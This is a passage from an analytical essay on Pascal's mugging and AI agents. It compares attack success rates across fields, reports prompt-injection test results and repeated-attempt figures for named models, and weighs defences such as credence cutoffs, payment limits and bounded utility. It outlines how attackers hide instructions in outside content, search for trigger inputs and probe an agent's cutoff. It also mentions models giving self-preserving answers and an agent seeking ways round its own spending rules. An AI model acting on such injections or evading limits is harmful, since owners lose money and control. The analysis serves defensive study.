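Whether forged evidence can push an agent's credence past ε depends partly on how the agent behaves, which people can test. They can try to deceive the agent many times and count how often they succeed. A designer could then compare the success rate with a success bound δ, as in cryptography. But the rates cryptographers work with are far too small for anyone to confirm by testing.

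### Attack success in three fields

In a 2018 keynote talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, the computer scientist David Evans compared the attack success rates typical of three fields. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini repeated the comparison in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* and gave the rate at which each field considers a scheme broken.

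| Field | Typical attack success rate | Broken if attacks succeed at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Systems security | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

According to the last row, a machine learning defence was doing well if it stopped half of the attacks, and people called it broken only when it stopped none. Evans and Carlini were talking about adversarial examples, inputs (often images) that an attacker has altered to make a model misclassify them. The row was only a slight exaggeration. *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* reports that Carlini and his colleagues tested 13 defences published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them, reducing the models' accuracy under attack to roughly zero.

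The table's figures measure different things, however. A cipher's 2^-128 is the chance that a single guess succeeds, whereas the figure for machine learning describes a sustained attack. It is fairer to compare the work needed for a likely success. Evans reported that an attacker who could only query an image classifier needed about 60,000 queries, or 2^16, to get one small photograph misclassified in a chosen way. An attacker who could see inside the model needed only 82 steps on average. Finding a 128-bit cipher key takes about 2^128 steps, even for someone who knows how the cipher works. Measured by effort, the gap between the fields was therefore as large as the table suggests.

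### Measured rates for agents

For today's AI agents, the closest equivalent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% (about 2^-8) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (about 2^-4) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

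The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. They had advantages a real attacker might lack, such as seeing the agent's conversation before writing the attack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind without follow-up messages, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

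Some developers have tested what happens when an attacker can try repeatedly. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The tests differ, so only rows that share a test are comparable.

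| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan test | | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, same test as Opus 4.8 | | 2.0% after 15 |
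| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks typed into the chat | 0.05% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks hidden in outside content | 3.77% | |

Results have improved since 2018. The lowest non-zero rate in the table, 0.05%, is about 2^-11. That is still about two million times the 2^-32 that Evans gave for systems security. Attacks that arrive through outside content succeed far more often.

The rows with several attempts also show why a designer can't calculate the long-run risk from a single-attempt rate alone. If attempts on Opus 4.5 were independent, a 4.7% success rate would give the attacker a 38% chance of success after 10 attempts and a 99% chance after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, probably because almost all attacks fail in some scenarios, while in others they succeed quickly. Assuming independence would have overstated the risk here, but a designer who had only the 4.7% rate could not have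 known by how much. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from four developers, current to May 2026, only Anthropic showed how the success rate rises with repeated attempts.

None of these tests measures how an agent responds as a promised reward grows. In one of the competition's scenarios, for instance, a spoofed marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. An agent could resist nearly all such instructions and still pay Bostrom's mugger, or follow many of them and refuse the mugger. A direct test would keep the mugger's story and price fixed, raise the promised reward and record when the agent pays. An agent with an effective cutoff should refuse every time, while one that maximises an unbounded expected utility should start paying at some point, provided its credence in the promise doesn't fall as fast as the reward rises.

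### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e^-3 is about 0.05. So if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

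A tester therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below p. The costs in the last column are based on one cent per trial, which is cheap for an agent that has to read documents and use tools.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-10 | 3,100 | $31 |
| 2^-20 | 3.1 million | $31,000 |
| 2^-32 | 13 billion | $130 million |
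| 2^-40 | 3.3 trillion | $33 billion |
| 2^-128 | 10^39 | $10^37 |

Raising confidence in the result takes far fewer extra trials than showing a much lower failure rate. A tester who wanted the chance of being fooled by a lucky clean record to be 2^-40 instead of 5% would need only about nine times as many trials, whereas each halving of the failure rate to be shown doubles the number of trials.

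Published tests are near the top of this table. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection, and The Decoder notes that attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is an impressive result, but if the scenarios are a random sample of those the agent might meet, the upper bound is 3/129, or 2.3%. Similarly, Anthropic reports that an automated attacker got nothing useful out of Claude Fable 5.1 on any of 100 harmful questions, which is compatible with a rate as high as 3%. (The same attacker succeeded on 2 of 100 questions with both harmless and harmful uses.)

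The trials also have to be independent. A tester may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of ten basic attacks than from the ten attacks themselves. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the fault, the earlier trials were run on a different agent.

### Inputs an attacker would search for

Even trillions of trials without a failure would bound the failure rate only on the kind of input the testers used. Suppose an agent hands over its owner's money whenever a message contains one particular 12-digit number. On messages with random 12-digit numbers, it fails once in a trillion times, a rate of about 2^-40. An attacker who knows the number succeeds every time, just as someone can fool a primality test with a composite built for that purpose.

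The owner's safety depends on how hard the number is to find. If a wrong number produces no reaction, the attacker has to try about half a trillion on average. But if the agent reacts slightly differently when the first digit is right, the attacker can find that digit in at most 10 tries, move on to the next, and have the whole number after at most 120. Unlike good ciphers, neural networks often give some sign that a guess is nearly right. Many attacks on them work by making small changes to an input and keeping the ones that help.

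A tester can also search for bad inputs, as testers did in most of the tests above. If the search finds no failures, that is evidence about attackers who search in a similar way. The result may not last. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Two lines of research address failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave over many more queries. An ordinary test records only whether each query produced a bad output. Jones and colleagues instead measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the bad output in response to that query. A query that produces no bad output in a test may still have,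 say, a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing one.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. This is roughly the figure for the most dangerous of n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

−log Q(n) ≈ C/n^k,

where they estimate the constants C and k from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. As an invented example, suppose Q(100) is 10^-8 and Q(1,000) is 10^-4. Ten times as many queries halved the exponent, so the forecast is 10^-2 for 10,000 queries and 10^-1 for 100,000.

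In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used small samples of these queries to forecast the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their settings for this task, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the worst ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

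They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output from up to 500,000 queries, each tried once. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20. In another experiment, the method forecast fairly accurately how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst of many system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

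A developer can use these forecasts to anticipate failures, but not to show that a failure rate is anywhere near as low as 2^-40. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to the 3.3 trillion in the table above would take more than nine. They also assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries and did not consider attackers who adapt to the model.

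As n grows, C/n^k shrinks towards zero, so Q(n) approaches 1. If this pattern continued indefinitely, some query would eventually work almost every time, and the only uncertainty would be how many queries it took to find it. With a random 128-bit key, by contrast, every guess is equally likely to be correct.

### Estimating what sampling cannot see

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrower problem. Given a model and an exact procedure for generating random inputs, they wanted to estimate the probability of a particular output, even if the output was far too rare to observe. They point out that a tester who sees no failures can't tell a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

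The experiments used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input, such as strings of random Spanish words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. Running each model on 2^32 random inputs, about 4 billion, gave the true probabilities, and target tokens were chosen from those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method was then limited to 2^16 runs, about 65,000, in which ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

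The best methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate to compensate. Suppose the target appears only when the input contains a word that occurs once in a million inputs. The method could put the word into half of its inputs and count each success as two millionths of a success. After a handful of runs, the average would be one in a million, which is the correct rate.

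Importance sampling only works if it can find inputs that trigger the event, so Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need such inputs. One splits the model's internal activity on each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, turning 2^16 real runs into 2^32 artificial ones. It did worse than importance sampling, partly because it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be.

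Later work has extended this in several directions:

- Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same small models and range of probabilities. They broke each rare event into stages, as a one-in-a-billion event might be nine successive one-in-ten events. Their method was often more accurate than the recombination method when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could still win, because it tends to err on the high side.
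- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate a probability of about 10^-4 that a model gives a harmful answer, using only 500 samples. The samples come from a version of the model altered to be less safe, with a correction afterwards. Five hundred clean samples from the original model would only give an upper bound of 0.6%.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied a staged method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. They looked at wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers, and warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often it happens in real use.

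The smallest of Wu and Hilton's probabilities is 10^-9, or about 2^-30, so it is possible to estimate probabilities too small to show up in a modest number of tests. But that estimate was for one token from a tiny model, on inputs with a known distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of messages that muggers will send to an agent, and the agent may take many steps to hand over money.

Wu and Hilton also consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Importance sampling would fail to estimate the probability of a particular hash, because finding an input that produces it is infeasible. But anyone can estimate that probability as 2^-256 by treating the function's output as random. Cryptographers get their much smaller numbers this way, by understanding how the function works, and nobody has a comparable understanding of a large language model.

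### No key length to increase

An AI agent has no security parameter like a cipher's key length, because no known setting lowers its failure rate by a predictable factor.

Developers can lower the rate. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, a gain of about 1.5 bits. Anthropic found that new safeguards for its browser agent cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, a gain of about 2.5 bits. Fourteen more improvements of that size would bring the rate to about 2^-40. But the developers had to measure each gain afterwards, and one improvement doesn't guarantee another.

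Making the model larger or more capable isn't a substitute, because capability correlated only weakly with resistance in the competition. Training on adversarial examples helps against image attacks, but Raff, Benaroch and Farris note in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current methods for making models robust are costly and reduce their accuracy. Carlini lists certified defences as an exception to the general failure. These come with a proof that small enough changes to an input won't alter the model's answer. A small change is easy to define for an image, for example as a limit on how far the pixels change, but much harder to define for a mugger's story, because changing one word can change what the story claims.

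The most natural candidate for a security parameter is the number of independent checks. Suppose each of several filters misses 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, six filters together miss 0.01^6 = 10^-12 of attacks, or about 2^-40, and each additional filter cuts the failure rate by another factor of 100. But if one attack in 1,000 can get past every filter, the combined failure rate stays at about 1 in 1,000 however many filters the designer adds. Such shared weaknesses seem common, since Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

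Raff and colleagues argue that other design choices can sometimes avoid the risk without making the model itself robust. For example, a bank could refuse any agent payment above $100 unless the owner has approved it with a digital signature. The chance of forging the signature depends on a key length, so the designer again has a security parameter for this one action. However, a signature only shows who approved a payment, and the owner still has to decide whether to believe the mugger.

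## Can attacker cost justify an agent's cutoff?

Cryptographers choose a key length by working out what an attacker can afford. A designer could try to choose an agent's credence cutoff, ε, in the same way, by arguing as follows:

1. A cutoff is good enough if no attacker with realistic resources can gain by attacking an agent that uses it.
2. An agent that listens to strangers' offers will face attackers.
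3. The designer can estimate what each attempt costs an attacker and how many attempts there will be.
4. So the designer should derive the cutoff from those estimates.

None of the works discussed so far makes this argument in full. The argument, the numerical examples and any objections without a cited source are original analysis.

### Which premises hold up

We can safely assume that the agent will face attackers. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend warns him about a gang that preys on people who maximise unbounded expected utility. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* points out that giving in would make things worse, because others would learn that a few unfounded claims about big enough numbers could control someone's decisions.

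But many long shots involve no attacker. Russell's characters imagine future donors choosing between nets that protect children from disease and a project to build magical machines, which would help far more people if it worked. These donors are honestly estimating how much good they can do, and nobody is trying to cheat them. A cutoff based on attackers' budgets is irrelevant to their choice, but an agent with a single cutoff would still apply it.

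Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, recommends comparing the cost of getting around a defence with the attacker's resources, a long-standing rule in computer security. For example, it makes little sense to design CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) that no machine can solve, because attackers can cheaply pay people to solve them. An agent's designer can probably estimate costs and numbers of attempts, at least roughly, by looking up the price of sending a message and counting the messages that arrive. It is much harder to estimate how believable the best of those messages will be.

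The weakest premise is that a cutoff is good enough if no attacker can gain. An agent with ε = 1 ignores every uncertain claim, so no mugger can profit from it, but it also ignores every uncertain warning. Raff and colleagues avoid this mistake when they analyze whether a company should make a machine learning model robust to attacks. They count the robust model's extra errors on ordinary inputs as well as the attacks it stops. If 1% of inputs are attacks, all errors are equally bad, and the ordinary model is 95% accurate, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting its extra training cost.

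The same comparison works for offers. Suppose one offer in a billion is a genuine warning, and ignoring it costs the agent's owner $10 million on average. Ignoring all offers then costs one cent per offer. If the agent listens and loses $1,000 to a mugger once in a million offers, listening costs a tenth of a cent per offer, so the owner is better off with an agent that listens, even if it is occasionally cheated.

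### Who sets the odds

An attacker can't change the odds of guessing a key that its owner picked at random, but a mugger writes the offer and can set the reward based on how likely the victim thinks it is to be paid.

The difference in effort also favours the mugger, who can make a promise ten times larger by typing one more zero. In cryptography it favours the defender, because lengthening a key adds far less work for the key's owner than for the attacker.

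Papernot observes that an attacker's job is generally easier when the defender has to commit to an approach first and the attacker can respond. Cryptographers also commit first, by publishing the cipher, but each user then chooses a random key that the attacker hasn't seen. An agent with a fixed cutoff has no such secret to choose.

A defender of the argument could reply that the mugger's real cost is making the promise believable. Forging bank letters or building a fake research institute takes money and time, and the designer could try to estimate this cost. That would be closer to what cryptographers do, but they have formulas for calculating the chance that an attacker with a given budget finds a key. Nobody has a formula for how much a forger's budget would raise an agent's credence. A forger can also reuse the same documents with every agent.

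### How rational cryptography limits the stakes

Rational cryptography treats the people using a protocol as self-interested instead of dividing them into honest users and attackers. Some cryptographers in this field have studied players who maximise expected utility and might profit from a very unlikely break.

*A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) considers the game of chicken, in which each of two players either dares or backs down. If both back down, they get 4 points each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they get nothing.

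A trusted mediator can help the players by picking at random among the three outcomes in which at least one player backs down, then telling each player only their own move. Neither can gain by disobeying, and each gets 3⅓ points on average. Without a mediator, their best fair option is to take turns daring, which gives them an average of 3 points each.

Dodis and colleagues replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol. This creates a new temptation, because a player who guessed the secret key could learn the other player's move. If both were supposed to back down, the player could dare and get 5 points instead of 4. Both players are supposed to back down in a third of games, so knowing the other's move is worth a third of a point per game. If the chance of guessing the key is 2^-128, trying to guess it is worth about 10^-39 points.

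Even this tiny gain would matter in standard game theory, where a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium only if no player can gain anything by switching to another strategy. Dodis and colleagues therefore define a computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by switching. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) explains that the limit on computing power is essential, since players without it could break the cryptography.

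Players in this theory ignore negligible gains, which isn't the same as ignoring negligible probabilities. The expected gain from a break is at most

probability of a break × largest possible gain.

Dodis and colleagues note that the payoffs in their game don't depend on the security parameter. As the key gets longer, the largest gain stays the same and the probability shrinks at a negligible rate, so their product is negligible too.

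Katz (2008), in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, assumes that players are indifferent to negligible changes in utility and requires only that utilities be computable in polynomial time. This allows exponentially large utilities, since writing down 2^k takes only k + 1 bits. A game could offer a payoff of 2^(2k) with probability 2^-k. The probability is negligible, but the expected gain is 2^k, so Katz's players would care about it.

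In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015) explain why players should ignore negligible gains. Someone who earns 1 point for breaking an encrypted message can always do slightly better by making a few more guesses, and so has no best strategy. But a fixed standard for what counts as negligible no longer makes sense if payoffs can grow or shrink exponentially. They rule out such cases by requiring every nonzero payoff to lie between two fixed sizes.

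*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) describes a protocol in which players don't benefit from cheating, without asking them to ignore anything. In the basic case, three people each hold a share of a secret and need all three shares to reconstruct it. Each wants to learn the secret and would prefer to be the only one who does. The protocol runs in rounds, and in most of them nobody learns anything. A player whose turn it is to send a share can't tell whether the other two are about to send theirs.

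A player who withholds the share at that point learns the secret alone if the others do send theirs. Otherwise, the others notice the cheating and stop, and nobody learns it. The cheater succeeds with probability

α²/(α² + (1 − α)²),

where α is a number the designer chooses. A smaller α makes cheating less attractive but makes the protocol slower, since it takes 5/α³ steps on average.

Suppose learning the secret with the others is worth 1, learning it alone is worth 100, and not learning it is worth 0. Then α must be below about 0.09, and the protocol takes at least 6,600 steps on average. If learning it alone were worth 10^18, α would have to be about 10^-9, and the protocol would take 5 × 10^27 steps. Halpern and Teague acknowledge that the designer must know enough about the players' utilities to choose α.

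A mugger doesn't fit any of these restrictions. The mugger can name the payoff after learning the agent's credence. If someone promised one of the three players a reward of 10^30 for cheating, and the player gave the promise even a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, no practical value of α would deter that player.

Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, allow payoffs of any size and change how players compare their options. Here is one of their examples, with κ as the security parameter:

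- Option X pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its expected value is 1.
- Option Y pays 2^(2κ) with probability 2^-κ and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 2^κ.

A player imagines trying each option many times and compares the average results instead of the expected values. The number of tries can be any polynomial in κ. If κ is 128 and the player imagines 128^5 = 2^35 tries, the chance that Y ever yields a reward is at most 2^-93. The player therefore prefers X, even though Y's expected value is 2^128 times larger.

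The new equilibrium would not make an agent refuse Pascal's mugger. Psomas and colleagues prove that it is the same as an ordinary Nash equilibrium in any game whose payoffs are bounded and don't depend on κ. In such a game the probabilities stay fixed while the number of imagined tries keeps growing, so the player eventually sees even the rarest payoff. Bostrom's Pascal has a fixed 10^-16 chance of a fixed 10^18 happy days, so by this method he would still hand over his wallet.

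A designer could fix the number of tries instead. An agent that imagined 2^45 tries would have only about a 0.4% chance of ever seeing the mugger pay, so it would almost always prefer to keep the wallet. But the number of tries is itself a kind of cutoff, and the designer would have to justify choosing 2^45. One possible justification is that the agent will face about that many choices in its lifetime, which has nothing to do with attacker cost.

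### A million agents and a $1,000 limit

Suppose a company runs a million agents, and each gets 10,000 offers a day for ten years. That is

10^6 × 10^4 × 3,650 = 3.65 × 10^13 offers,

or about 2^45. As a cryptographer might, the company wants the expected number of successful deceptions over the whole ten years to be below 2^-20, about one in a million. Each offer may then succeed with probability at most 2^-20/2^45 = 2^-65, or about 3 × 10^-20.

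Now suppose that each offer costs the attacker $0.001 to send, and that the agent can't give away more than $1,000. If a fraction r of offers succeed, the attacker's average profit per offer is at most

$1,000 × r − $0.001,

which is negative when r is below 10^-6. That rate is 37 trillion times higher than 2^-65, yet it is already low enough to make the attack unprofitable.

In general, the break-even rate is the cost of an offer divided by the most a success can bring in. The last column below uses the earlier rule that it takes about 3/r trials without a success to show that the success rate is below r.

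| Most an attacker can gain from one success | Break-even rate at $0.001 per offer | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10^-4 | 30,000 |
| $1,000 | 10^-6 | 3 million |
| $1 million | 10^-9 | 3 billion |
| $1 billion | 10^-12 | 3 trillion |
| no limit | none | no number is enough |

The case for a cutoff depends mostly on the limit on losses. At one cent per trial, showing that the success rate is below 10^-6 would cost about $30,000. Showing that it is below 2^-65 would take about 10^20 trials and cost $10^18. An attacker would break even at a success rate of 2^-65 only if each success were worth $37 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual economic output.

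An unprofitable attack can still do a lot of damage. At the break-even rate, the company would lose $10 per agent per day, or $36.5 billion over the ten years. The attackers would have spent the same amount, so those seeking profit would give up, but someone who wanted to hurt the company might not. An attacker could also persuade an agent to delete a database, which might cost the company a lot of money without earning the attacker anything.

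The calculation also assumes every offer is equally likely to succeed, but attackers can reuse a story that works. Suppose someone spends $100,000 to find a story that fools 1% of the agents. Each offer using it brings in $10 on average and costs a tenth of a cent, so the attacker recovers the $100,000 after about 10,000 offers. Even the best story anyone can find has to have a success rate below break-even.

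The company can deal with this by also limiting its total losses. If it stopped all the agents' payments to strangers after $50,000 of unexplained losses, nobody could recover a $100,000 investment. But an attacker willing to lose money could then shut down those payments for all million agents.

### Can anyone trust a figure of 2^-65?

The company could not confirm from its own records that the success rate was as low as 2^-65. Even if all 2^45 offers failed, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 2^-43, three million times higher. The estimate of 2^-65 would have to come from an analysis of how the agents work, and the chance of a mistake in that analysis would be far greater than that.

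Credences this small are no easier to check. An agent with a credence of 2^-65 in a promise should expect about one in 37 quintillion such promises to be true. Russell's characters mention research on how badly people estimate small risks. An agent would not have a long enough record of similar cases to correct its errors.

The company's choice of target still makes a big difference to ε. A lower ε lets more muggers through, so a maximum success rate sets a minimum for ε. To find this minimum, the designer has to know how the agent's credences in false promises vary. In the invented model from earlier, the exponent of the agent's estimate is normally distributed around -15 with a standard deviation of 1. We also assume here that every false promise above the cutoff succeeds.

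| Highest acceptable success rate | Lowest ε if the standard deviation is 1 | Lowest ε if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 6 × 10^-11 | 3 × 10^-6 |
| 2^-65 | 1.4 × 10^-6 | none below 1 |

With a standard deviation of 1, the economic target gives a cutoff of about one in 18 billion, while the cryptographic target gives a cutoff that makes the agent ignore one-in-a-million risks. With a standard deviation of 2, even the economic target makes the agent ignore those risks.

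So attacker cost can help justify ε, but only together with a reliable model of the agent's errors. The model matters at least as much as the cost. In the table, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the cutoff by a factor of more than 50,000 with the attacker's costs unchanged.

Razdan bases the cutoff on the chance that the agent's reasoning has failed, so it doesn't require an estimate of attacker cost. Razdan compares the cutoff to a black hole's event horizon because no evidence can raise a hypothesis back above it.

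This is true only if a failure in the agent's reasoning explains every piece of evidence at least as well as the hypothesis does. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 10^-12 to a promise being true and 10^-10 to its own reasoning having failed. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the promise is true as if the reasoning has failed would then make the promise ten times as likely as the failure.

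Razdan's example of 10^-10 is also hard to reconcile with the definition of failure, which includes malicious deception as well as faulty hardware. In the prompt injection competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model. If that rate is representative, ε would have to be at least 1 in 200, and an agent with a cutoff that high would ignore many real dangers.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the cutoff

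In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Papernot applies a similar principle, open design, to machine learning. Insiders can leak a secret model, and attackers can often build a copy good enough to practise on by sending the original carefully chosen inputs and observing its outputs.

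Keeping ε secret would not help much either. Suppose an attacker knows only that ε is between 10^-40 and 1, but can roughly control how believable an offer seems and can tell whether the agent takes it seriously. The attacker can find ε to within a factor of ten in six offers by testing the middle of the remaining range of exponents each time, so the secret protects the agent about as well as a six-bit key. Papernot makes a similar point about systems that withhold answers when their confidence is below a threshold. Attackers will probably adapt to the threshold, though doing so takes more effort.

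So the designer has to assume that attackers know ε, and set it above the highest credence a lie can produce in the agent. The agent will then also ignore honest strangers who have little evidence.

### Limits on losses and charges for offers

A limit on what the agent can give away works regardless of what the agent believes. Even an agent with no cutoff and an unbounded utility function can't pay more than $1,000 if its bank refuses larger payments. The bank has to enforce the limit, because an agent that expects an astronomical reward for paying $5,000 has a strong reason to look for a way around any rule it enforces itself.

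The limit also has to cover repeated payments, because an agent that gets 10,000 offers a day could lose $10 million a day in payments of $1,000. Some losses are hard to limit, because one short message can give away a password. The agent also can't act alone on a genuine opportunity or emergency that costs more than the limit.

Charging for offers makes attacks more expensive. If a stranger has to pay $1 to make an offer, the break-even rate with a $1,000 limit rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. With a $10 limit, it rises to one in ten.

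A deposit could be even more effective. Suppose a mugger who asks for $5 has to leave $10, which the agent returns only if the promise comes true. The mugger then loses $5 even when the agent agrees, so the attack is unprofitable at any success rate. But an honest person whose promise takes 20 years to come true might not want to leave a deposit for that long.

Both methods would also exclude people with useful warnings who can't pay or don't think it is worth the trouble. An agent could accept warnings for free, but muggers can phrase their offers as warnings. The agent also can't charge for instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, because the agent fetches the page itself.

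### Bounding utility

An agent whose utility is capped at B will pay at most p × B for a promise with credence p. If B is $1 trillion and the credence is 10^-15, the agent will pay at most a tenth of a cent, which is what the offer cost to send. The cap improves on a fixed cutoff because the agent demands more evidence when a stranger asks for more money. The credence must be at least 5 × 10^-12 for the agent to pay $5, and at least 10^-9 for it to pay $1,000. But a mugger whose forged documents raise the credence to 10^-9 can still collect the $1,000.

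Razdan has three objections to requiring a bound. An agent designed to make paperclips might value each additional paperclip as much as the last, which is not obviously irrational. A reward might also raise the bound itself, for instance by giving the agent a longer life or more computing power. Finally, choosing a utility function just to avoid muggings seems ad hoc.

The point about raising the bound applies to a limit on utility per year or per unit of computing, but not to a limit on total utility, because a longer life would count towards the same total. The other two objections are about what rationality requires, but a designer might reasonably accept an ad hoc bound if it made the agent safer and the agent's owner didn't care about differences in utility above it.

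The owner may well care about them. Suppose a stranger truthfully warns an agent about a pandemic that will cost the world $10 trillion, and a $5,000 precaution would prevent it. The stranger has little proof, so the agent's credence is only one in a billion. The precaution is still worth $10,000 in expectation. The remedies would affect this genuine long shot in different ways:

| Remedy | What happens to the warning |
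|---|---|
| ε of 10^-6, set high because attackers know it | The agent ignores it. |
| $1,000 limit on payments | The agent has to ask a person to approve the $5,000. |
| $1 charge for offers | The agent takes the precaution if the stranger pays the $1. |
| Utility bounded at $1 trillion | The agent values the precaution at $1,000 and refuses. |

The limit on payments lets an unlikely but genuine warning succeed only if the person who has to approve the payment is paying attention. Muggers can also send requests above $1,000, and someone who has already rejected hundreds of them that day will probably reject the genuine warning too.
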